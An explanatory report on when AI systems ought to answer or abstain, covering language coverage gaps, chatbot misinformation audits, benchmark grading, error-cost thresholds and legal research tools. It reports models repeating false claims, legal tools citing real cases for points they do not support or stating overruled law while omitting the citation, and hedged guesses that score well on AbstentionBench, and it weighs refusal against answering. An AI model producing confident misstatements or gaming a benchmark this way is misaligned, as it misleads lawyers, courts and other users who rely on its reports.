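An answer threshold that looks neutral can leave some groups with fewer answers than others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The researchers sent 1,000 requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each system chose one of 59 purposes for the request and gave a probability for each option. If the highest probability was at least 0.9, the request counted as handled automatically. Otherwise it went to a person.

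OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified a question about the time when it was asked in English, Swahili and Javanese. It assigned the right option probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic answer.

All three systems had lower coverage in each of the other 50 languages than in English. For gpt-6-luna, coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Part of the gap exists because the systems are less accurate in most other languages. To allow for this, Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a system classified correctly in both English and the other language. The English version still cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

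Banning abstention would give English and Swahili speakers equal coverage but expose Swahili speakers to more errors. The published figures imply that gpt-6-luna's first choice was wrong for about 22% of English requests and 34% of Swahili ones. With the threshold in place, the system acted wrongly on about 3% of all English requests and 2% of all Swahili ones. The threshold protected Swahili speakers from errors at least as well as English speakers, but more Swahili speakers had to wait for a person. Yao and colleagues did not measure how long that wait would be or how well the person would respond.

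A separate threshold for each language did not solve the problem. When the researchers set each one to allow 5% selective error, English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. Machine-translating each request into English worked better. At the 0.9 threshold, it cut the gap on requests classified correctly in both languages to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but at the 5% error target, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points.

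The bias also appeared in a smaller check using requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written, so translated test questions do not seem to be its only cause. Human translations of these requests into English cleared the threshold 25.0 to 33.4 points more often than the originals, again counting only requests that the system classified correctly in both versions.

Ravikumar proposes that developers report each group's abstention rate alongside the share of answers that are correct, and compare questions of equal difficulty. It is appropriate for a model to abstain more often on one group's questions if it is less able to answer them, but not if it is equally able. A failure rate that combines wrong answers with abstentions cannot distinguish these cases. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found that leading chatbots failed on more than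 half of news prompts in Russian and in Chinese, but they counted both false claims and non-responses as failures.

### News chatbots that stopped declining

Users may prefer even a less reliable answer to a refusal. Changes to commercial chatbots are consistent with this but are only indirect evidence. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers updated their chatbots to answer more prompts and gave them access to the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

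NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with prompts based on false claims in the news and records whether each chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no response. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares NewsGuard's results from August 2024 and August 2025. The company also published monthly results in between, including *April 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

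| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots stopped declining to answer and repeated nearly twice as many false claims, which NewsGuard describes as a structural trade-off. They also debunked more claims, where the debunking rate for each August is what remains after subtracting the other two figures. NewsGuard's monthly audits count a non-response as a failure, just like a false claim, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. If repeating a false claim does *L* times as much harm as debunking one does good, the chatbots of August 2024 performed better only when *L* is above about 0.8.

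The trade-off was not constant either, since false claims and non-responses both fell between April and July 2025. Part of the variation may come from the test, because the claims change from month to month and the audits covered 10 or 11 chatbots. Chatbots also gained web access during the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise in false claims came from answering more prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) later found that chatbots debunked false narratives more often than the AI summaries above search results did.

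These audits show which chatbots developers released, not whether users wanted them. Even if users preferred the newer chatbots, that would be weak evidence that the users were better off, because someone who believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it. A survey would be more informative if it told users which answers were wrong before asking which chatbot they preferred.

### Alternatives to a full abstention

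A model that cannot answer fully can still give part of the answer, state its uncertainty, ask for missing information or refer the user to a person. Tests differ in which of these count as abstention.

Suppose a lawyer asks a model how many days' notice a customer must give to end a contract. Clause 14 requires written notice and refers to Schedule 2 for the period. Schedule 2 sets the period at 60 days, but nobody has uploaded that schedule. The table shows how seven possible replies would score under the published grading rules of three benchmarks.

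| Reply | AA-Omniscience | AbstentionBench | DeclineCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell from these documents." | Not attempted | Abstained | Abstained |
| "Clause 14 requires written notice. Schedule 2 sets the period, but it is missing." | Not attempted | Abstained | Abstained |
| "Probably 30 days, but I'm not certain." | Incorrect | Abstained | Answered |
| "Please upload Schedule 2." | Not attempted | Abstained | Abstained |
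| "Ask the contracts team, who should have the signed copy." | Not attempted | Abstained | Abstained |
| "30 days." | Incorrect | Answered | Answered |
| "The contract has no notice period." | Incorrect | Answered | Denied the premise |

Grading methods differ most clearly on hedged guesses. AbstentionBench counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so a model could do well on its unanswerable questions by adding "I'm not certain" to every answer. Jackson and colleagues would mark the same reply wrong because it gives the wrong number. The stricter grade seems more appropriate for a lawyer who has to send the notice, because she might write down "30 days" and forget the caveat. A hedge is more useful when the model gives a probability and past results show that its probabilities are reliable.

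A net score gives zero points to a bare refusal, a partial answer, a request for Schedule 2 and a referral to the contracts team. The lawyer would probably find the partial answer most useful, since it tells her what is missing and where the period should be. But someone has to check its claim about clause 14, and a grader who records only "not attempted" would miss any error in it. The request helps if she has the schedule but otherwise uses up a turn. The referral helps only if the team is available and has the signed copy.

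A scoring rule can reward a helpful abstention with *b* points, the opposite of the charge for abstaining described earlier. The answer threshold is then

(*L* + *b*) / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 3 and *b* = 0.2, the answer threshold rises from 75% to 80%, because a model should be surer of its answer when the alternative to answering is better. KGHaluBench similarly awards one point for declining a question on which three correct facts would earn three points, so a model should attempt the question if it expects to get more than one fact right.

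The grades should change if the file includes Schedule 2. The right reply is then "60 days", and a model that asks for the schedule has failed to read the file. A test with only unanswerable contract questions would reward a model that always asked for more documents, so it also needs matched questions that include the schedule, like the paired Arctic questions.

These grades fit short answers better than reports. Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with separate, gradable answers and leaves partial answers in long documents as an open problem.

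### Minimum coverage

A common compromise is to permit abstention but require a minimum coverage, usually with a limit on selective error. For example, a release rule might require the model to answer at least 60% of the questions and get no more than 10% of those answers wrong. Model B passes with 70% coverage and 7.1% selective error. Model A fails, as does a model that declines nearly every question.

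If the minimum coverage is too high, it can force a model to guess. If the rule required 80% coverage, Model B would have to answer 100 of the 300 questions it declined. If one in six of those answers were right, the same rate as across all 300, it would add about 17 right answers and 83 wrong ones. Its selective error would rise from 7.1% to about 17%, which would break the rule's error limit. The rise could be smaller if the model were better at ranking the declined questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but a developer who relaxed the error limit to meet the coverage target would be releasing extra answers that were mostly wrong.

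An overall minimum can also hide low coverage for a small group. If 90% of the requests to gpt-6-luna were in English and 10% in Swahili, its overall coverage at the 0.9 threshold would be about 57%. The model would pass a 50% minimum even though it answered only 36% of the Swahili requests. A separate minimum for each language would reveal this, but it would require enough test questions in every language.

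A model could also reach 60% coverage by answering routine questions about payment dates while declining every question about liability. Weighting questions by importance or setting minimum coverage for each subject would prevent this, if the organisation knew in advance which questions mattered most.

Coverage also counts right and wrong answers equally. An accuracy minimum is often a better safeguard, because only right answers count towards it. With a 60% accuracy minimum and a 10% limit on selective error, Model B still passes, and extra guesses would not help it pass. Neither minimum ensures that the model will behave the same way after release, when users may ask harder questions or phrase them differently. An organisation would have to keep recording how often the model declines, and check a sample of the declined questions to see how many it could have answered.

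## Why a wrong answer may count for more than a missing one

A lawyer who reads "I don't know" knows she still needs an answer. If the model invents a court case instead, she may cite it in a filing, and correcting that can take far more time and money than the research she skipped. This is the basic argument for an asymmetric threshold, which penalizes a wrong answer more than an abstention. Like the case for allowing abstention, it assumes that readers often miss errors and that there is another way to get the answer. It also assumes that an undetected error does more harm than an abstention. The argument is stronger if the error also harms people who did not choose to use the tool.

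Even under these assumptions, how much more a wrong answer should count than a missing one depends on the consequences of each and on how many errors a reviewer catches.

### Deriving the weight from costs

The figures in this example are invented. A firm uses a model to answer research questions, and a reviewer checks every answer. Checking a right answer takes 5 minutes. If the model abstains, an employee spends 30 minutes finding the answer. A wrong answer that the reviewer catches takes 35 minutes, 5 to check it and 30 for an employee to find the right one. A wrong answer that she misses counts as 3,000 minutes, which represents all the later harm and repair.

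If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the average cost of a wrong answer is

0.80 × 35 + 0.20 × 3,000 = 628 minutes.

An answer with a probability *p* of being right therefore costs 5*p* + 628(1 − *p*) minutes on average, while an abstention always costs 30. The model should answer when

5*p* + 628(1 − *p*) < 30.

This simplifies to 623*p* > 598, so *p* must be above 96.0%.

If reviewers catch 99% of errors, a wrong answer takes an average of 0.99 × 35 + 0.01 × 3,000 = 64.65 minutes. The same steps give *p* > 34.65 / 59.65, or 58.1%.

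The error penalty *L* follows from the same costs. Compared with an abstention, a right answer saves 25 minutes and a wrong one loses 598 minutes when reviewers catch 80% of errors, so *L* is 598/25, or about 24. When reviewers catch 99%, *L* is about 1.4. The difference comes entirely from the review, because the model, the questions and the harm from a missed error are the same in both cases.

The table also gives the combined total of working time and harm for two models over 1,000 questions. Model A answers every question and gets 300 wrong, while Model B declines 300 and gets 50 wrong. Without a model, the firm would need 500 hours.

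| Errors caught | Error penalty *L* | Answer threshold *t* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.5 | 98.3% | 7,646 hours | 1,469 hours |
| 80% | 23.9 | 96.0% | 3,198 hours | 728 hours |
| 90% | 12.1 | 92.3% | 1,716 hours | 480 hours |
| 99% | 1.4 | 58.1% | 382 hours | 258 hours |
| 100% | 0.2 | 16.7% | 233 hours | 233 hours |

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the firm would do better without either model. Model B becomes worth using when reviewers catch more than about 89%, and Model A when they catch more than about 98%. If they catch everything, the two models cost the same, and the threshold depends only on the time spent on checking and manual work, as in the earlier staff-time example.

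The example assumes that manual work is free of errors. If employees make an unnoticed mistake 1% of the time, each piece of manual work takes an average of 60 minutes instead of 30, including the time lost to mistakes. The threshold at an 80% catch rate then falls from 96.0% to about 91.5%. A firm that assumes its employees make no mistakes will therefore set its threshold too high.

### The cost of an undetected error

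The result in this example depends mostly on the 3,000-minute figure, and the actual harm from a wrong answer varies widely between uses. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. They also note that OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers, so any error penalty above zero would fit that ranking.

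*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences from medical notes. Models had hallucinated in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations were significant, meaning that they could affect a patient's care.

The main objection to assuming that missed errors do a lot of harm is that most errors are trivial. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* supports this objection. It covers 100 visits summarised by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old, and concludes that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. If a missed error in the invented example wasted 100 minutes instead of 3,000, the threshold at an 80% catch rate would fall from 96% to 42%.

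But an average can hide rare disasters. A mean penalty of 3,000 minutes could come from 99 harmless errors and one with a penalty of 300,000 minutes. A study of 100 visits could easily include no such error, so a low average in a small sample is weak evidence for a low penalty.

A missing answer is less harmful than a wrong one only if the reader can see that it is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a test in which people and six AI models looked for flaws in chains of reasoning about images. Omissions were harder to detect than contradictions or hallucinations. A summary that silently leaves out an allergy can therefore do as much damage as one that invents an allergy, so the argument for treating wrong answers as worse does not apply to it. In some tasks, such as screening documents for relevance, a missed item can be the more serious error.

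### How often reviewers catch errors

Several studies have planted errors in AI output to see how people respond. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people three AI responses each on everyday decisions, such as planning a trip. One response was correct, one broke a requirement the user had stated, and one contradicted its own source. Six people identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error.

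Unlike these participants, who had little at stake, doctors are used to high stakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

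Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but not enough to make review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of readings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, only 19.8% of readings by inexperienced radiologists were correct, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. In the invented example, a catch rate of 45.5% would put the answer threshold above 98%.

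Both medical experiments compared wrong advice with right advice. Neither shows how the doctors would have done with no advice, which is what an abstention would have given them. Part of the gap in the doctors' performance comes from losing helpful suggestions, so the figures overstate how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. A trial with a third group that received "I don't know" on the flawed cases would measure that difference directly.

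The errors were also unusually frequent, occurring in half of the cases in one experiment and 12 of 40 in the other. When errors are rare, reviewers may become less alert, or each error may stand out more. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references survived journal review. They also estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation on arXiv, where moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Many journal reviewers may not see this as their job either. These estimates are for normal review, and a deliberate check of every reference would catch far more.

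A more accurate model may also make errors that are harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the model's explanation. The most accurate of the seven models tended to score worst, mainly because their explanations for wrong answers were more convincing. Most of the raters were language models, but a small study with 19 students gave similar results on whether explanations help. The students judged 83.6% of mathematical answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

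The number of errors that do harm depends on how often a model is wrong and how often reviewers miss its errors, so both rates matter for a release threshold. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and reviewers miss a tenth of those errors, 1% of all its answers are undetected errors. A newer model that gets 5% wrong has the same share of undetected errors if reviewers miss a fifth of its errors.

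Abstention can also affect how carefully users check answers. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, an AI assistant asked half of the 180 participants two clarifying questions before it answered. Those participants reported greater satisfaction, but they spent less time evaluating the answers and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. Clarifying questions may therefore make users too confident in the answers that follow.

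### Whether better review makes the penalty unnecessary

The strongest objection to this evidence is that organisations can improve the review instead of restricting the model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its recommendations again contained errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

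People may also check more carefully when an error would matter more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants described adjusting their checks to the likely consequences of a hallucination. Encountering errors may also make people check more. According to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Students who check more are also more likely to find invented citations, so the link could run in either direction.

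People probably overstate their own diligence in reports of this kind. In a survey described in *GhostCite* (2026), 86.7% of respondents said they verified references, but 41.5% admitted to risky practices. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when they worked with AI.

Software can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked several models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the faulty citations. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false.

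Suppose the firm in the invented example used such a checker alongside reviewers who catch 80% of errors. If the checker and the reviewers missed errors independently, only 3.1% of errors would get past both, and the answer threshold would fall from 96% to about 80%, not counting the time spent on false alarms. But their misses would probably overlap, because errors that are hard for a person to spot are often hard for software too. Omissions, for example, were the hardest errors for both people and models to find. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of wrong page references, which a busy reader might also overlook.

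Better review is therefore an alternative to a high error penalty, but an organisation should lower the penalty only after measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch. It could measure this by planting known errors in a sample of the model's answers.

### Harm to people who did not choose the tool

A model's errors may also burden people who did not decide to use it. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. When the person filing a document does not check the citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to. The opposing client may have to pay for the hours spent looking for cases that do not exist.

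Invented scientific references spread the harm across more people. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in these references tend to be already prominent, with 68.8% more publications than those in a matched sample of real references. Each scientist who loses credit this way loses only a little and is unlikely to notice.

If a firm ignores the time that others lose to its errors, it will set its threshold too low. Suppose a missed error takes up 3,000 minutes, of which the firm loses only 300 and opponents, courts and clients lose the rest. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, counting only the firm's lost time would justify a threshold of 70%, while counting everyone's would justify 96%.

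Legal penalties give users a reason to avoid errors that harm others, but probably not a strong enough one. Courts fine lawyers who cite invented cases, and injured clients can sue. If these penalties matched the harm, a firm that considered only its own interests would choose the right threshold without giving extra weight to third parties. But Liu and colleagues describe sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied. Some judges have imposed harsher sanctions because lighter ones had failed to deter the conduct, and the number of affected filings kept growing. Courts also cannot sanction errors that nobody discovers.

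### The cost of leaving a question unanswered

The invented example assumes that an employee can answer any declined question in 30 minutes, so each abstention is a small loss. If the question has to wait for a specialist, the calculation should also include the harm from the delay. If a declined question counts as 300 minutes lost in total, and a caught error therefore counts as 305, the threshold at an 80% catch rate falls from 96% to 65%.

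Some people have nobody else to ask. As Liu and colleagues note, courts have recognised that people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI tools. These people are also the least able to detect invented citations, because they often cannot search commercial legal databases and may not know that AI can invent cases. Both an abstention and an error do them a lot of harm. If nobody catches errors and an abstention sets them back 1,500 minutes, half as much as an error, the threshold is about 50%.

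The objection about unmet need is therefore valid, but it changes only the weight given to a wrong answer, not the method. It has the most force for services that people use because they cannot afford a professional, and less in a law firm or hospital, where staff without the model would do the work as they did before.

Using an answer also takes work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. AI drafts often missed clinical context and in some cases could add editing work. If a right answer in the invented example took 20 minutes to check instead of 5, the threshold at a 99% catch rate would rise from 58% to 83%. If checking took 30 minutes or more, even a perfect model would save no time.

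### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) deals with a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. It builds on a rule the two had published in 1975 for cases in which no further test is available. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *C* the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

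*C* / (*B* + *C*).

Answering a question corresponds to treating, and abstaining to withholding treatment. *C*/*B* is then the error penalty *L*, and the formula is the same as *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*). In the invented example with an 80% catch rate, *B* is 25 minutes and *C* is 598 minutes.

In the medical version, either mistake can be the worse one. If a treatment is safe and the disease is deadly, *C* is much smaller than *B*, and the doctor should treat even when the disease is unlikely. Likewise, a model should offer a doubtful answer when a right one would help a lot and a wrong one would do little harm.

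The 1980 paper adds the option of a test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the higher one, and tests and acts on the result between them.

A model can likewise check an answer before giving it. Suppose an extra check takes 5 minutes and passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With the firm's costs at an 80% catch rate, the model should abstain when its confidence is below about 78%, run the check between about 78% and 99%, and answer without it above about 99%. Many questions that would go to an employee under a single threshold of 96% could instead go through the check, and most of the right answers among them would pass.

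The comparison with medicine is weaker on who bears the harm. A patient usually receives both the benefit and the harm of a treatment and can discuss the trade-off with the doctor, but a court or an opposing client has no say over a law firm's model. A doctor can also adapt the decision to one patient's wishes, whereas a release threshold often applies the same weight to thousands of users.

It also fails where the probability is unreliable. A doctor can often estimate the chance of disease from studies of similar patients, but a model's stated confidence would need to be recalibrated before it could be used this way.

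### The standard of proof in law

Courts face a similar choice between two errors. In *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above

1 / (1 + *D*<sub>g</sub> / *D*<sub>i</sub>),

where *D*<sub>g</sub> is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *D*<sub>i</sub> the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, which resembles the usual standard in civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%.

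The factor of ten recalls the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But his remark compares numbers of errors, which also depend on the evidence in a court's cases. Justice Harlan's opinion in *In re Winship*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case, is closer to Kaplan's reasoning. Harlan explained that the standard of proof is higher in criminal cases because convicting an innocent person does more social harm than acquitting a guilty one, while in civil cases an error against either side is about equally harmful.

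The legal comparison fits the problem of third parties well because a defendant, like them, did not choose to bear the risk of error. Prosecutors do not set the standard of proof, since they want a conviction. By the same principle, those who profit when a model answers more questions would not set the penalty for wrong answers.

The comparison with criminal trials does not hold for abstention, because a court has to reach a verdict. An acquittal usually ends the matter for good, while a declined question can go to a colleague or wait for better evidence. Abstaining often does less harm than acquitting a guilty person, which supports a higher threshold for models in settings where help is available.

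Legal theorists also dispute whether a probability is enough for a verdict. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, only 499 paid, so a random spectator has a 50.1% chance of not having paid. Few people think the organisers should win a case against that spectator on this probability alone, even though it exceeds the 50% threshold. Most would want evidence about that particular person.

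A lawyer who signs a filing has a comparable duty to check its citations. If 96% of a model's citations were sound in testing, that is little evidence about any particular citation, so she has to look up the case. She still has to do this when an answer threshold is used to decide which citations are worth showing her.

### Costs without a common scale

Minutes are a convenient unit for research work but a poor measure of an injury or a wrongful eviction. Some critics would say that no number of saved minutes can compensate for such harm, so a single error penalty makes no sense. Combining time and harm into one total can also hide unfairness, because the firm may save the time while a client suffers the harm.

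Any confidence threshold implies a weight for errors. An organisation that lets a model answer at 90% confidence acts as if an error were nine times as bad as a right answer is good, even if it never chose that ratio. This gives people a definite figure to dispute, though it does not prove that the harms are comparable. Refusing to accept any risk of serious error, whatever the benefit, would mean that no fallible model or employee could ever answer a serious question.

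People who cannot agree on an exact error penalty may still agree on a range. Model B scores higher than Model A whenever the penalty is above 0.2, so a hospital that thinks an error is between 2 and 50 times as bad as a right answer is good can choose Model B over Model A without agreeing on an exact figure. Deciding whether to use Model B at all is harder, because its score falls below zero at a penalty of 13, which is within the hospital's range. For harms that people refuse to trade against any benefit, a separate limit or veto may express their view better than a very large penalty.

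### Who chooses the weight

A company that sells a model has an interest in the size of the error penalty, because a small change can alter which model ranks first. When Ravikumar raised the penalty in his SimpleQA ranking from 1 to 2, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first place to fifth and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet rose from fourth to first. The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.3, and the test provides no basis for choosing a penalty above or below that value.

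A low penalty for wrong answers does not always benefit the seller. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer a model that declines often, since users who receive no answer rarely sue. Its customers then lose out when their questions go unanswered.

Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that buyers can see how models rank given how serious a failure would be for them. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers would also let them do this. Both approaches help buyers compare finished models, but neither helps a buyer whose supplier has built in a fixed answer threshold and will not change it.

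A seller can also lower the weight on wrong answers indirectly, by assuming that customers review every answer well. In the invented example, a seller that assumed reviewers catch 99% of errors would set the threshold at 58%. If the customer's reviewers caught only 80%, the customer would lose about 266 minutes on average for each answer given at 58% confidence, compared with 30 minutes for an abstention.

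## Legal research, clinical notes and document screening

An error penalty that suits one task can do harm in another. In legal research, the main danger is a false statement of law that a lawyer repeats to a court. A draft clinical note can injure a patient through what it adds or leaves out. In document screening, the worst mistake is usually discarding a document that mattered.

### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

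The companies that run the main US legal databases also sell research tools built on language models. These tools search the database for documents relevant to a lawyer's question, then pass them to a model, which writes an answer with citations. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce hallucinations because the model can work from the text of the cases. Some vendors claimed much more, with LexisNexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

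Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024. The tools were Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers registered their questions in advance so they could not pick them to suit the results. About 40% were general questions of law, including some from bar exams, and 35% depended on a particular court, place or date. The rest asked for simple facts or contained a false premise.

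People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. They marked a response as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. Incomplete responses included refusals, true statements that did not address the question, and factual claims without a citation, so this grade is broader than abstention. Another grader relabelled 48 responses and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

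| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and corresponds roughly to selective error. Practical Law failed to give a full answer to most questions, yet the answers it did give were about as unreliable as Westlaw's. Its many incomplete responses were largely due to its small library, which held only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, whereas the other two tools searched cases and statutes. Its high abstention rate therefore did not mean that it was good at choosing which questions to decline.

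Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to include a mistake. If false statements had been equally common per word in both tools, the extra length would have raised the rate in the last column from 21% to about 31%. Length can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which Magesh and colleagues tested as a general-purpose comparison. However, their prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from abstaining. The results are also dated, because the researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing during the study and vendors have had more than two years to replace the underlying models.

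### How the penalty changes the ranking

The study's three grades allow the same calculation as a test of short questions. In the table, an incomplete response scores zero and a hallucinated one scores minus *L* points.

| Error penalty *L* | Answer threshold *t* | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1.4 | 58% | 0.41 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
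| 3 | 75% | 0.14 | −0.57 | −0.31 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.88 | −2.55 | −1.33 |

Lexis+ AI scores highest at every penalty because it had the most accurate responses and no more hallucinated ones than either rival. Practical Law overtakes Westlaw once the penalty *L* passes about 1.4, but both score below zero by then, so a firm that set the penalty that high should have used neither.

The penalty at which a score falls below zero matters more, and for Lexis+ AI it is about 3.8. Using the figures for the hypothetical law firm described earlier, the tool would have saved time only if reviewers caught about 97% of its false answers. That estimate is uncertain, because a hallucination rate of 17% measured on 202 questions is compatible with a true rate of 12% to 23%.

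Scoring incomplete responses as zero also makes Practical Law look better than it is, because a lawyer has to read a response to find out that it is useless. Deducting 0.2 points for each incomplete response would raise the value at which Practical Law ties with Westlaw from 1.4 to about 1.8.

### Errors behind a real citation

Most of the hallucinations Magesh and colleagues published as examples involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court held. Lexis+ AI described a California precedent on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that overturned it. Each link led to a real document, so the promise of hallucination-free linked citations may have been true in a narrow sense.

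Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts legal mistakes by what it takes to find them. A free database lookup shows whether a cited case exists. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point. A citator, an index of how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether the case is still good law. Recognizing a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute.

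The earlier cost example implies that the penalty should be higher for errors that reviewers miss more often. Suppose a firm looks up every citation but reads few of the cases. It can catch an invented case in a minute, but a case the model misread may end up in a filing, so the misread case is the worse error for this firm, even though invented ones attract more attention. For a firm that checks nothing, an invented case is worse because the other side can easily prove the mistake.

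Removing citations to overruled cases can make a legal research tool's errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged. A release rule that penalized only citations to overruled cases would favor a tool that omitted those citations but still stated the overruled law.

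Readers can also easily mistake a false statement for an abstention. When a user asked about the standard of causation in certain employment claims, Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not definitively ruled, although a recent decision of that court had settled the question. An answer that the law is unsettled is itself a claim about the law, and a lawyer may rely on it when advising a client. An abstention would state that the tool found no ruling and, ideally, list the searches it ran.

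Newer tests have moved from single questions to whole briefs. Hicks reports on research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey built the test from public court records but has a commercial interest in the results, so this is not independent evidence. The findings also do not show whether current tools hallucinate less than those of 2024. They do suggest that heavily penalizing false statements is not enough, even in law, because that penalty does not apply to a dropped argument.

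For statements of law, a threshold should still lean towards abstention, because a lawyer who receives no answer can usually search the database herself and has to read the cases anyway. The list of retrieved cases should lean towards including doubtful ones, since reading one takes her a few minutes, while omitting a relevant case could leave her unprepared for the other side's best argument.

### Court decisions on invented citations

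Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026. By 12 October the count had risen by half to 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks puts the number that involve licensed lawyers at more than 800.

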